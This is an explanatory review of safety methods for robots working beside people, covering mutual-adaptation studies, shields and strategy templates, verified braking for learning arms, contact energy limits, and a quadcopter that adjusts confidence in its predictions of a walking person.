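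The second experiment (n = 43) tested the effect of repetition. Participants carried the table four times, and halfway through the researchers reset the robot's estimate of α so that it would try again to lead everyone to Goal A. They expected people who had refused to switch to trust the robot more after it gave way to them, and therefore to become more willing to switch. Trust did rise among those people (p < 0.001), but adaptability did not rise significantly, with 47% of participants going along with the robot in the first half and 53% in the second (p = 0.518). Everyone who had switched before did so again, but only 13% of the others, about three people, changed their minds. That is too few to show an effect, even allowing for the 47% and 53% coming from the same participants.

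This is probably because those who refused had succeeded by refusing. Their confidence that they could complete the task also rose (p = 0.033), and at the start of the experiment, people with less confidence and more trust had been more likely to switch.

A third experiment (n = 58) tested whether α carries over from one task to another. After the table task, participants had to pass the robot in a hallway. Each participant chose a side, and the robot started on a conflicting course. Of those who had not adapted in the table task, 79% did not adapt in the hallway either, while only half of those who had adapted did so again. Adaptability in the first task was a statistically significant but weak predictor of adaptability in the second, explaining about 12% of the variation.

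One participant wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." People who had refused to switch in the table task had seen the robot give way, and many expected it to do so again. The model treats α as a trait that the robot uncovers, but here α depended partly on how the robot had behaved. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to believe the robot is more adaptable, but they left testing this to later work. If people in a real corridor had learned to expect a robot to move aside, it would have to do so every time, including when its sensors were dirty or its estimate of α was wrong.

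A related study, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), did use a physical robot. In it, 51 people from the local community used a joystick to steer an assistive arm towards one of two bottles. The researchers first asked each person which bottle they wanted, then declared the other one the better choice. With the mutually adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people were steering towards the robot's bottle by the last of three trials. With a robot that followed the user's preference, 2 of 17 people changed goals at all. Trust in the mutually adaptive robot was higher than in a robot that ignored the user (p = 0.010) and not significantly different from trust in the robot that always followed the user.

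These results agree well with the online ones, so the basic effect probably does not depend on the video format. Here, though, only the robot could move the arm, so nothing physical stopped it from ignoring the user. The designers therefore had to penalise disagreement, and how far the robot respected its user depended on the penalty they chose. They gave the robot's bottle 11 points and the user's bottle 10, and subtracted 0.32 for each step of disagreement, so the robot's bottle was worth about three steps of overriding the user.

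### Why a high expected reward is not a safety guarantee

None of these studies set out to prove anything about safety, but it is easy to read more into the word "optimal" than it can bear. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, state the robot's aim in general form. It should choose the policy π_R that maximises

E[ Σ R(x_t, a_R, a_H) | π_R, π_H ]

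where R is the reward at each step, x_t is the state of the world at time t, a_R and a_H are the robot's and the person's actions, and E is an average over the ways in which the person might behave, which π_H describes.

An action can have a good average outcome and still occasionally cause a terrible one. Suppose a robot in a hallway gains 2 points if it holds its course and the person steps aside, but loses 1,000 if they collide. If it estimates the chance of a collision at one in a thousand, holding course has an expected value of about +1, so the planner chooses it. At a hundred encounters a day, the robot will collide with someone about once every ten days, even though the planner is working as designed and its estimate is correct.

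The designer can make the robot step aside by raising the penalty for a collision to 10,000 points, but this works only if the human model estimates the probability of a collision accurately enough. If the model's estimate is one in ten thousand, the expected penalty is 1 point and the robot holds its course, even though a person who has learned to stand their ground might collide with it one time in fifty.

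The inference can also become certain too soon. In the worked example, the robot gave α = 0 a probability of 0.8 after two refusals. If the person now switches once, α = 0 is ruled out, because someone with that value never switches. The first refusal had already ruled out α = 1, so after three observations the robot gives α = 0.5 a probability of 1, and no later action by the person can change that. This happens partly because the model allows only three values, but any such model has trouble if α itself changes, and the joystick study explicitly assumes that α stays fixed throughout the task.

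The table-carrying planner had no information about injury. Its reward was positive at the two goals and zero everywhere else, with no term for force, speed or contact. Nikolaidis and colleagues claim that their policy improves teamwork, and they call it optimal only "under the assumed human adaptive behavior model". A related planner from the same group can choose to fail on purpose so that the person learns what the robot can and cannot do. This may teach the person well, but an engineer would want to restrict which failures the planner could choose.

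A more detailed human model would make the average more accurate. Görür, Rosman and Albayrak (2019), in *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots*, argue that one model is not enough, because workers differ in expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to collaborate, and one worker may replace another at a change of shift. Their robot has a library of policies, each computed for a different type of person. After each task, it updates its estimate of its partner's type and chooses a policy to match. They tested it only with simulated people at a simulated conveyor belt. Even if it worked equally well with real people, each policy would still maximise an average. A robot that carries real tables also needs limits on speed and force that hold for every value of α, like those a verified stop gives a robot arm.

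### Shields and strategy templates

Computer scientists have another way to deal with an unpredictable partner. They treat the task as a game in which the robot and its surroundings take turns, and an algorithm works out the positions from which the robot can win whatever the other side does. If winning means never reaching a forbidden state, those positions make up the safe set.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used such games to protect systems that learn by trial and error. The engineer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. An algorithm then computes a shield from the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice afterwards, as a safety filter for discrete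 actions. In one example, a car is heading for a cliff, and the shield has to slow it down long before the edge.

The proof still holds when the learner changes, but it may not hold if the model of the surroundings is wrong. The model must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the surroundings might do, such as the second worker's faster approach at the assembly station.

A shield that only forbids actions would allow a robot to stay still forever. Carrying a table also requires progress, which logicians call liveness, meaning that something good must eventually happen. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, built shields that enforce both safety and liveness, and that users can alter while the robot is running. In their simulated factory, a robot moves around a grid collecting rewards. Users can add walls or new destinations, and the software recomputes the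 shield. They can also turn up a parameter that determines how strongly the shield pushes the robot towards its obligations, for example when its battery is low and it must reach a charger. The robot avoids the walls at every setting, so users can adjust the push towards progress without weakening the safety rule.

These shields use permissive strategy templates, which Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, applied to robots working with people. A strategy says what to do in each situation. A template instead gives a few local rules that an infinite number of strategies satisfy:

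- Some actions are unsafe, and the player must never take them.
- The player may take certain other actions, called co-live, only a finite number of times.
- If a certain situation keeps recurring, the player must keep taking at least one action from a specified group, called a live group.

The algorithm produces one template for the robot and one for the person. If both follow their templates, the robot completes its task. The person's template allows every course of events in which the robot succeeds, so the person never has to cooperate more than the task requires.

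In one demonstration, a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot's task is to keep returning to layouts in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells are side by side. The person wants to fill a diagonal, but the robot has no information about this goal. Several layouts meet the robot's requirements, including one that fills the middle cell of each side and others that fill the centre and three corners. The centre and any three corners always include a complete diagonal, so those layouts meet both goals. But if the robot committed to filling the middle of each side, it and the person could keep undoing each other's work forever.

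The robot avoids this by choosing at random among the actions its template allows each time it reaches a situation. If one choice makes no progress because the person is pursuing something else, the game eventually returns to the same situation and the robot may choose differently. This adaptation is modest, since the robot does not estimate what the person wants and may take a while to find a layout that suits them both. The advantage is that it has no learned estimate that could be wrong, and it only tries actions that the template allows.

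Sometimes the person's goal conflicts with the robot's, and the robot can't resolve the conflict by choosing different actions. For example, the person may keep returning a block to the centre when the robot needs that cell empty. The robot then displays a request, such as to take the block away. It tracks how often the person breaks the rules about co-live actions and live groups, and makes requests while that frequency exceeds a feedback threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.07, it tolerates violations up to a rate of 7%. It warns about unsafe actions whatever the threshold.

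The block game had about 7,000 states, and computing the templates before play began took about 6 seconds. Gitelson and colleagues used the game to show that the method runs on a real arm, not to measure how people respond. Their quantitative results come from a simulated kitchen, where the robot and a simulated person make soup, each following a recipe hidden from the other. When the recipes were the same, the robot never made a request. When the recipes differed but one soup could satisfy both, as many as 95% of runs produced such a soup when the robot made frequent requests. When no soup could satisfy both, the two cooks took turns at a threshold of 0.07, each getting their own soup about half the time. A lower threshold favoured the robot, and a higher one favoured the person.

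The simulated person was a program that acted according to fixed probabilities, so it could not become annoyed by requests, start ignoring them or learn that the robot would eventually make do. The human participants in the hallway experiment had learned something very similar about HERB. The 50–50 split at 0.07 is therefore a result from one program and should not be used as a setting for real workplaces.

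The guarantee has the same weakness, because it depends on the person keeping to their template, or at least eventually listening to the requests. This assumption is more transparent than a value of α, since it consists of a list of actions that the robot can check and display, but it is still an assumption about what a person will choose to do. Gitelson and colleagues explain that they need it because there would usually be no strategy that succeeds against every possible behaviour. A person who keeps removing blocks, for example, can always prevent a layout. Relying on some cooperation is reasonable for a task such as arranging blocks, where the worst outcome is an unfinished pattern. Relying on it to prevent injury would be a mistake, because a person can still move a hand into danger after the robot displays a warning.

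"Unsafe" in a template also means only that an action would endanger the task. The game includes turns and blocks but not the arm's motion, and real people reach across the table when it isn't their turn. A template can be used to choose which block to place next, but the arm's motion still needs a safety filter or a protective distance that must work even if the person ignores every request.

### How people change with exposure to a robot

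The table-carrying planner treats the person's α as constant, and a template sets the same rules for someone's first day as for their hundredth. Several studies have looked at how people change as they get used to a robot, but few were designed to test how those changes affect safety.

People become more skilled as they repeat a task, which makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to the robot's adaptation. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) therefore included a robot that did not adapt. Each of 32 people did seven rounds of a shared painting task with each of four systems, which adapted where they worked, when they worked, both or neither. Adapting where the robot worked reduced the researchers' penalty for interference in space (p < 0.001), and participants agreed less that the robot had got in their way. Adapting its timing reduced the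 corresponding penalty for timing (p < 0.005). The comparison is good evidence that the adaptation itself helped over seven rounds, but not that it prevents injuries or would still help after months of working together.

Even simple physical habits can shift. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2025) recorded how hard people pulled when a robot handed them objects and how they used their hands, and observed changes as the handovers went on. A robot that learns from someone's first few attempts how hard a pull should make it let go may later hold on too long or let go too early.

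Fatigue changes people within a single shift. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes a polishing task in which a high level of automated assistance helped workers recover from fatigue but reduced their awareness of the situation. It also describes robots that give more assistance when a worker's heart rate variability indicates stress. If the polishing result applies to these robots too, they would make workers less aware of the situation when they were already under stress. That could well be worthwhile, as long as no one relies on the worker to notice when the robot goes wrong.

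*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* reports two studies from 2026 in which people worked with an industrial robot that used eyes or arrows to indicate what it would do next. Trust fell after a misleading cue and recovered as the robot became reliable again. Average trust rose before the error, as expected, but the statistical tests did not confirm the increase. In the table-carrying experiment, people who trusted the robot more were more likely to switch to its strategy. One visible mistake might therefore lower a person's α mid-shift, just after the robot has estimated it.

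The most direct evidence of reduced caution comes from *Exploring human-robot cooperation with gamified user training*, a 2024 study in which people lifted a table with a real robot. Over ten scored trials, one user learned to move smoothly from approaching the table to lifting it, but scored lower in the tenth trial than in the previous three because they started to lift before the robot had finished gripping. The experimenters saw similar haste in other participants and at other stages of the task, and they connect it with growing comfort. These are a supervisor's observations, not a controlled comparison, so they don't show how common the effect is. Still, one would expect such haste from people who are getting better at a task, and a robot that had learned its timing from the user's careful early trials would not have been ready for the early lift. This robot was not allowed to start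 lifting until its grip was complete, however practised the user was, so the user lost only a few points.

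## A robot arm that learns beside a worker and keeps a verified stop

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) let a robot arm learn beside a person through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn a reward. As in the games described earlier, a shield checks the policy's choices. Here it makes sure that the arm can always stop before anyone reaches it, so the arm's safety does not depend on predicting what the person will choose to do. The shield's rules and its assumptions about people stay fixed as the policy adapts.

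In the simulation, an arm with six joints stands on a workbench. It has to move to a target position while a person walks up to the bench and works with a wrench.

### One control cycle

Five times a second, the policy decides where the joints should go next. The shield runs 250 times a second, so it checks each decision about 50 times while the arm carries it out. In each 4-millisecond cycle, it does the following:

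1. It takes the next 4 ms of the motion that the policy has asked for.
2. It appends a braking motion that would then bring the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
3. It calculates where each part of the person's body could be at every moment until the arm stood still. This reachable set starts from the measured position, with an allowance for measurement error, and grows in all directions at the highest speed that the shield assumes a person can reach.
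4. It calculates the space that the arm would occupy over the same period and checks whether the two ever overlap.
5. If they don't overlap, the arm makes the 4 ms step. If they do, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

A joint of the simulated arm turns at up to 2 radians per second and needs about 0.23 seconds to stop from that speed. Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s, so a hand could cover about 0.46 m in that time. At a quarter of that speed, the joint stops in less than 0.08 s, and a hand could cover only about 0.16 m. An arm that has started to brake may therefore pass the check again at a lower speed and continue without stopping fully.

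### Why the proof holds for any policy

The proof is by induction. It shows that at the start of every cycle, the arm has a verified braking motion available.

At the very beginning the arm is standing still, and its braking motion is simply to stay there. Now suppose that it has a verified braking motion, B_k, at the start of cycle k. The shield checks the policy's proposed step together with the new braking motion, B_(k+1), that would follow it. There are two possible results:

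- The check succeeds. The arm makes the step and starts the next cycle with B_(k+1).
- The check fails. The arm carries out the first 4 ms of B_k and starts the next cycle with the rest of B_k.

In the second case, the rest of B_k is still safe because the earlier check covered everywhere the person could go until the arm stood still, including wherever they moved in the last 4 ms. So the arm always has a safe way to stop.

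The policy only proposes the step, so this argument holds whether or not the proposal is sensible and whether or not the policy has changed since the previous cycle. In the simulation, the arm's first 5,000 decisions were random, and the shield treated them exactly like the later ones. The calculation of the person's reachable set uses nothing that the policy learns, so this arm can't repeat the mistake made at the assembly station, where a learned walking speed replaced a worst-case one.

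### What the proof assumes

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) extended the shield to permit some contact and listed its assumptions in more detail.

The first assumption is that the sensors detect the person and measure the position of each body part to within a known error and delay. In the laboratory, a motion-tracking system did this. Thumm and colleagues say laser scanners or depth cameras could do it too. But a camera might miss a worker behind a stack of boxes. The shield would then calculate no reachable set for that worker, and the proof wouldn't apply.

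Human speed must also stay below the assumed maximum. The 2022 shield used 2 m/s, while the 2024 framework uses 1.6 m/s for every part of the body. Both cite ISO 13855, but the standard's lower figure is for walking, not reaching. A hand reaching out at 2.0 m/s for 0.2 s could be 8 cm outside the set the 2024 framework calculates. Restoring the higher figure for hands and arms would close this gap, but the robot would have to slow down more often.

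The guarantee also depends on a correct braking model. In 2022, Thumm and Althoff assumed that the arm follows its planned motion exactly. The later framework allows for a bounded error, but the experiments used an ordinary controller, and the evidence that such a bound can be established comes from other work. Worn brakes or an unexpectedly heavy part could therefore invalidate the guarantee.

Finally, this approach requires accepting that contact with a stopped or slow robot is harmless. In the 2022 simulation, a person walking into the stationary arm counts as a "safe collision". The 2024 framework counts only the robot's energy because it assumes that people do not actively move into hurtful contact. But a moving person also brings energy to a collision. Thumm and colleagues give the effective mass of a hand as 0.6 kg, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 J, more than the 0.49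 J that the framework lets the arm bring to a blunt contact with a hand. The assumption is reasonable for people who can see the arm and are moving carefully, but less so for people in a hurry, like the users who began lifting a table before the robot had gripped it.

### Collisions with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff compared the shielded arm with one that learned the same way without a shield. When the targets were random, the unshielded arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of training episodes, and the shielded arm had none. By the end of training, both reached the target about 65% of the time, although the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the person walked into it after it had stopped. In the remaining 25%, it ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

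In a second experiment, the person always stood on the shortest path to the target. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that. It never learned to go round the person, probably because each collision ended the episode and left it little chance to practise anything else. The shielded arm learned to go round and had no dangerous collisions.

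The shield therefore barely reduced performance in the first experiment and improved it in the second. The absence of dangerous collisions is weaker evidence of safety in a real workplace. All the human movement came from a single recording, which the researchers shifted by up to 20 cm and one second between episodes. As long as the simulation satisfied the proof's assumptions, a dangerous collision could have happened only if there was a mistake in the software or the proof.

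### The price of assuming the worst

The main objection to worst-case reachable sets is that they make the shield brake for movements that almost never happen, such as a worker lunging at the arm while tightening a screw 40 cm away. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the machine, and that the robot then needs time to start moving again.

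One remedy is to penalise the policy whenever it triggers the brakes, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In one test task, a penalty of 0.01 changed nothing, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the robot to avoid triggering the shield above all else. The researchers therefore checked each whole decision in advance. If it might trigger the brakes, the software replaced it with one that passed the check, either chosen at random or close to the original. Combined with the shield, this produced no safety violations and few emergency stops. The check makes the robot's behaviour smoother, but doesn't let it work any closer to people.

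Another approach is to let the robot touch people gently, since contact is unavoidable in handovers. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) provides eight simulated tasks with a shield included. The two handover tasks use a mode in which the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact.

The 2024 framework permits much faster contact by limiting the arm's kinetic energy, which is ½mv² for a mass m at speed v. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that might touch it, and whether the person could be clamped. A hand trapped against a table takes more force because it can't move away. For an edge against a hand, the limit is 0.02 J if clamping is possible and 0.375 J if it isn't. In one test, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact, so these limits allow speeds up to about 0.10 m/s where clamping is possible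 and 0.42 m/s where it isn't.

The shield again uses reachable sets to tell the two cases apart. It treats a contact as free only if it can rule out clamping, for example because the hand can't reach the table in time, or because the gap between arm and table is wider than the hand. For the widths of body parts, it uses the 95th percentile of the population. Some people are larger, and the framework assumes that someone tells the system when a particularly large person is working there.

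To measure how much each rule reduces the robot's motion, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each beside a stationary robot. They then replayed the 30 recordings with a simulated arm that moved back and forth across the shared workspace.

| Rule for the arm | Share of its unprotected motion that it completed | Proven safe under the stated assumptions |
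|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment, like the 2022 shield | 59.2% | Yes |
| Obey the energy limits, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| Obey the energy limits, separating free contact from clamping | 92.6% | Yes |

(The 0.25 m/s rule fails because even a light robot with a sharp edge can cause injury at that speed.)

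The objection is therefore right about the 2022 shield, which would have lost about 40% of the arm's motion in close work. Allowing contact recovered 23 percentage points, and separating free contact from clamping recovered another 10. These figures come from people working beside a robot that stood still, but a trial with a real moving arm gave similar results, with the new framework keeping 94% of the motion and the older rule 56%. Neither experiment shows how people would behave after weeks beside an arm that no longer stops for them.

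The researchers also tested whether the arm stayed within its energy limits. In 100 clamping tests with a force-measuring device, covering five body parts and four tool shapes, no reading exceeded the permitted force. In 145 collisions with a pendulum, the pendulum never gained more energy than the limit. These tests support the energy calculation but not the detection of people. In the clamping tests, for example, the researchers gave the shield the body part's position.

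### Braking along the path

A safety filter can also slow a robot down by disrupting its policy. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied this with diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and generate several actions at a time by gradually refining random noise. A filter that pushes the arm aside can put it in a position unlike those in the demonstrations, where such a policy can behave erratically. Braking instead keeps the arm on the path the policy generated. The researchers also gave the policy no direct information about the arm's speed, so that slowing down would not in itself make its inputs differ from the demonstrations.

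In one task, a real arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The arm succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with verified braking, but in only 43% with a filter based on a control barrier function. Parma and colleagues greatly increased output with barrier-based filters, but their arm did planned pick-and-place work and did not depend on a policy learned from demonstrations.

Across sorting, handing over blocks and feeding, the average success rate was 79% without a filter and 80% with verified braking. The unfiltered policies broke the safety condition 56% of the time, and the filtered ones never did. The condition fails whenever a person moving as fast as the model allows could reach an arm that has too much energy, so a violation doesn't mean that the arm hit someone. For feeding, the runs that Römer and colleagues counted used a printed face with a hole for the mouth,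 and they tried the task with a real person only as a demonstration.

The safeguard can still lower the robot's success rate. In separate simulations, the average rate fell from 91% to 70% when the researchers switched to the kind of motion control that their filter needs, before they added any safety braking. With braking on, the rate was 69% or 72%, depending on whether the arm had to avoid contact or only limit its energy.

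### Harms outside the guarantee

The proof covers a moving arm striking a person, or striking them with too much energy, but not the other ways a robot can hurt people.

A sharp tool is dangerous even when it is barely moving. The 2022 shield ignores sharpness, so it would classify a hand pressed against a stationary blade as a safe collision. The 2024 framework has lower clamping limits for three kinds of sharp shape, but someone has to specify the worst shape each part of the robot can present. If a learning arm picks up a knife that nobody planned for, the limits for its blunt gripper will be much too high. In the feeding task, Römer and colleagues limited a fork near the eye to 0.001 J, while the 2024 framework allows 0.11 J for a blunt contact with the face.

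The framework's limits are meant to prevent both pain and injury when clamping is possible, but only injury in free contact. A worker could receive a painful knock without any breach of the guarantee. The limit for a wedge striking a free hand is 2.0 J, about four times the limit for a blunt surface. This odd result comes from combining ISO's limits for blunt contact with experiments on skin damage for sharp contact.

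The reachable sets also cover only the robot's links and the person, not a part that falls from the gripper. Emergency braking might make a loosely held part slip, since the arm in the 2022 simulation could brake five times as hard as it accelerated in normal use. Engineers would have to test the grip under that braking or keep people's feet out from under the load.

A stopped arm can also keep a hand pinned. The energy limits cover the first half second of a contact, when the force peaks. To handle the sustained force afterwards, Thumm and colleagues added a force sensor and a simple routine that reacts within 100 milliseconds. The routine worked in their tests, but the energy proof doesn't cover it.

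### Two methods for a person who enters the workspace

Some robots already know a motion when a person unexpectedly gets in the way. Tiwari, Nath and Prakash (2026), in *SafeDMPs*, let the robot change its path. It first learns the motion from one demonstration, as a dynamic movement primitive. This is an equation that moves the gripper as if a damped spring were pulling it to its goal, with an extra force that reproduces the shape of the demonstrated path:

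τ²a = α(β(g − x) − τv) + f + f_tube

Here x, v and a are the gripper's position, velocity and acceleration, g is the goal, and τ sets how slowly the motion unfolds. The constants α and β set the stiffness and damping, and f is the learned force. The last term keeps the gripper inside a tube, a region around the path that changes over time. It contains ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)), where e is −1 at one edge of the tube and +1 at the other. This logarithm is zero in the middle and its magnitude grows without limit towards either edge, so in theory the gripper can never leave. If an obstacle comes too close, the software treats it as a sphere and moves the path out to a fixed distance from the sphere's centre.

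The proof guarantees that the gripper stays inside the tube, but this protects a person only if the tube stays clear of them. Whether it does depends on where the camera last detected the person's hand. Tiwari and colleagues state no maximum human speed, and their algorithm uses the obstacle's current position without predicting where it will go. They widen the margin to allow for camera delay and noise, but if the system reacts a tenth of a second late, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s has travelled 16 cm. Any margin is therefore wide enough only up to a certain hand speed, which an engineer using the method should calculate.

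They also acknowledge that real motors can't supply an unlimited push at the edge of the tube. The arm's elbow could still hit someone even if the gripper stayed where it should, and they leave protecting people from the rest of the arm to future work.

The method's clearest advantage is computing speed. With both programs compiled, it calculated each command in 0.04 milliseconds, about 50 times faster than a learned controller with a control barrier function. It recovered more slowly after avoiding an obstacle, taking 0.63 s in the paper's results against 0.41 s for the barrier method, although Tiwari and colleagues claim that SafeDMPs recovers 35% faster. They also tested a real arm on picking and placing, wiping, and cleaning a whiteboard, with a mannequin standing in for a person. They report that the arm avoided unsafe contact, but not how many trials they ran.

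In *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Fawn and Scheutz (2025) consider a robot that has learned to sort objects alone and then has a co-worker reach into its space. They leave the learned policy unchanged and correct its commands with a safety field, V, that covers the tabletop. V is 0 at the goal and 1 in every unsafe region. Everywhere else it satisfies Laplace's equation, ∇²V = 0, so its value at each point is the average of the values around it. The temperature of a metal plate settles into the same pattern if the goal is kept cold and the unsafe regions hot. The field has no low points away from the goal where the robot could get stuck.

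The robot may use the policy's proposed velocity u if

∇V · u ≤ −kV

where ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest and k is a positive constant. If u fails this test, the software uses the closest velocity that passes. V must therefore keep falling as the robot moves, so the robot heads towards the goal and never reaches an unsafe region, where V is 1.

This argument assumes that the person is inside a region the robot already knows about and that the region doesn't move. If the co-worker's arm moves, the field changes too, and V can rise at the robot's position even though every command has passed the test. Fawn and Scheutz suggest drawing a box around the person's arms and updating it as they move, but warn that recalculating the field may take longer than the situation lasts. They also set aside cases in which the robot is already inside an unsafe region, which could easily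 happen when someone reaches in and the new box covers the gripper.

So far they have tested the method only in simulation, with an arm that moves across a table with obstacles. They report that the first trials succeeded but that the method still needs a quantitative evaluation, and they give no collision counts. A box covering everywhere the co-worker's arm could go before the next update would help, but calculating its size would require a maximum human speed, as Thumm and Althoff's method does. The software would also need the robot's stopping time, because a new velocity command does not take effect at once.

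## A quadcopter that tracks how well it predicts a walking person

Worst-case reachable sets make a robot brake for movements that people rarely make. A robot that predicts where someone is going can pass closer and stop less often, but only while its predictions are good, so it needs to check them. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built such a check, which the table-carrying robot lacked, for a small quadcopter that flies across a room where a person is walking. At every step, the quadcopter compares the person's movement with its model's prediction. When the two disagree, it predicts a wider range of movements and replans its path to allow for them.

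The quadcopter adapts its confidence in the human model and its estimate of the person's walking speed. The flight controller, the accepted collision probability and the goals included in the human model stay fixed.

### Confidence in a model of walking

The human model treats walking as a series of choices. Each possible step u has a value Q(u), and the person takes it with probability

P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ e^(βQ(u′))

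where the sum runs over all the steps available. This is a noisy-rational model, because better steps are more likely but no step is impossible. The number β controls how strongly the person favours the better steps. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and at a very large β the person almost always takes the best one.

Cognitive scientists use β to describe how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to describe how well the robot's model explains the person's behaviour. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but their path looks irrational to a robot that has no record of the spill. A low β therefore means only that the model is currently predicting the person poorly, whatever the reason. The robot can become more careful without finding out what its model has left out, and it needs only a few observations because it has just one number to estimate.

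For the quadcopter's model, the value of a step is minus the distance that the person would walk to the goal g if they began with that step from position x:

Q(u) = −|u| − |x + u − g|

Suppose the goal is far away and each step is 1 m long. A step straight towards the goal adds nothing to the total distance, a sidestep adds about 1 m, and a step backwards adds 2 m. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the three steps' values, which are 0, −1 and −2 relative to the best step.

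### What two sidesteps do to the estimate

Suppose that β is either 0.1 or 3, with equal probability. (The real system used about ten values.) The model then gives these chances:

| Step | Value | Chance if β = 0.1 | Chance if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 0 | 36.7% | 95.0% |
| Sideways | −1 | 33.2% | 4.7% |
| Backwards | −2 | 30.1% | 0.2% |

After each step, the robot applies Bayes' rule, as the table-carrying robot did for α:

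new P(β) ∝ P(step | β) × old P(β)

If the person steps sideways, the product is 0.047 × 0.5, or about 0.024, for β = 3 and 0.332 × 0.5, or about 0.166, for β = 0.1. When the two are scaled to add up to 1, the probability of high confidence falls from 50% to about 12.5%. A second sidestep cuts it to about 2%.

In this example, the robot loses confidence faster than it regains it. A sidestep divides the odds of high confidence by about 7, while a forward step multiplies them by only 2.6, so it takes about four forward steps to offset two sidesteps. This asymmetry is good for safety, though the exact ratio depends on the candidate values of β.

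Bayes' rule alone would make the robot slow to notice a change after a long period of good predictions. After 20 forward steps, the person would have to take ten sidesteps to bring the probability of high confidence below 50%. Fisac and colleagues add a smoothing step between updates, which moves the probabilities slightly back towards equality and so gradually discounts old evidence. If smoothing moves them 5% of the way each time, two sidesteps are enough. The probability of high confidence also levels off at about 98%, so the robot never becomes completely certain. The table-carrying planner had no such safeguard against becoming certain too soon.

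*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses a forgetting factor to similar effect when a person and a robot control the same system. The robot compares several models of the person, which differ in how many rounds of reasoning the person does about what their partner will do, and the forgetting factor gives recent prediction errors more weight. The robot then chooses the best response to the input it expects from the person. The simulations measured prediction error, task cost and control effort, so they show whether the estimate helps with the task but not whether it protects people.

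### Planning a path around the prediction

The quadcopter predicts the person's position a few seconds ahead by applying the step probabilities repeatedly and averaging the results over its current estimate of β. The likely positions form a narrow streak leading to the goal when confidence is high, and a broad patch around the person when it is low.

The quadcopter also can't follow its planned path exactly. The planner treats it as a point that moves at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction and can change velocity instantly, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and air currents push it off course. Fisac and colleagues handle this with FaSTrack, an existing method that computes in advance a flight controller and the furthest the quadcopter can stray from its plan while using it. This tracking-error bound is a box around the planned position, and it holds as long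 as the flight model is right and disturbances stay within an assumed limit.

A collision means that the quadcopter enters a square 0.3 m wide centred on the person, at any height. The planner widens this square by the width of the box, so a box 0.2 m wide would give a square 0.5 m wide. For each point on a possible path, the planner adds up the probability that the person will be inside the enlarged square, centred on that point, when the quadcopter would get there. It rejects the point if the total exceeds 1%, and replans as new predictions arrive.

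The calculation assumes the worst case for the robot but uses probabilities for the person. This is sensible because engineers can test a flight controller thoroughly, but the only firm limits they can put on a person's behaviour are physical. The 1% figure is a choice that Fisac and colleagues leave to whoever designs or operates the system. A figure that is tolerable for a tiny quadcopter would be far too high for an industrial arm.

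### The test with recorded walks

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew to its goal. They compared the adaptive robot with two that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. In the three-step example, β = 0.05 makes all the steps almost equally likely, while β = 10 gives a sidestep a chance of about one in 22,000. They measured how long each flight took and the smallest horizontal distance between the quadcopter and the person.

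In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about. All three robots did about equally well on distance and time. The researchers had expected the low-confidence robot to be slower, but it wasn't.

In the second scenario, people had to walk round a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. In the third scenario, people walked to two goals included in the robot's model and then back to their starting point, which the model did not include as a goal. The three robots kept similar distances, and the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

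Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring β makes paths safer and more efficient when the model is missing an obstacle or a goal. Their results support the efficiency claim in both cases, but the safety claim only for the missing obstacle. They also compared inferring β only with fixing it at either extreme. The most useful baseline would have been a well-chosen intermediate value, which might have done nearly as well.

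The people in the recordings couldn't respond to the simulated quadcopter. In a separate demonstration, a real palm-sized quadcopter called a Crazyflie flew around a person in a room. This showed that the software runs fast enough on real equipment, but one demonstration provides very little evidence about a 1% collision rate.

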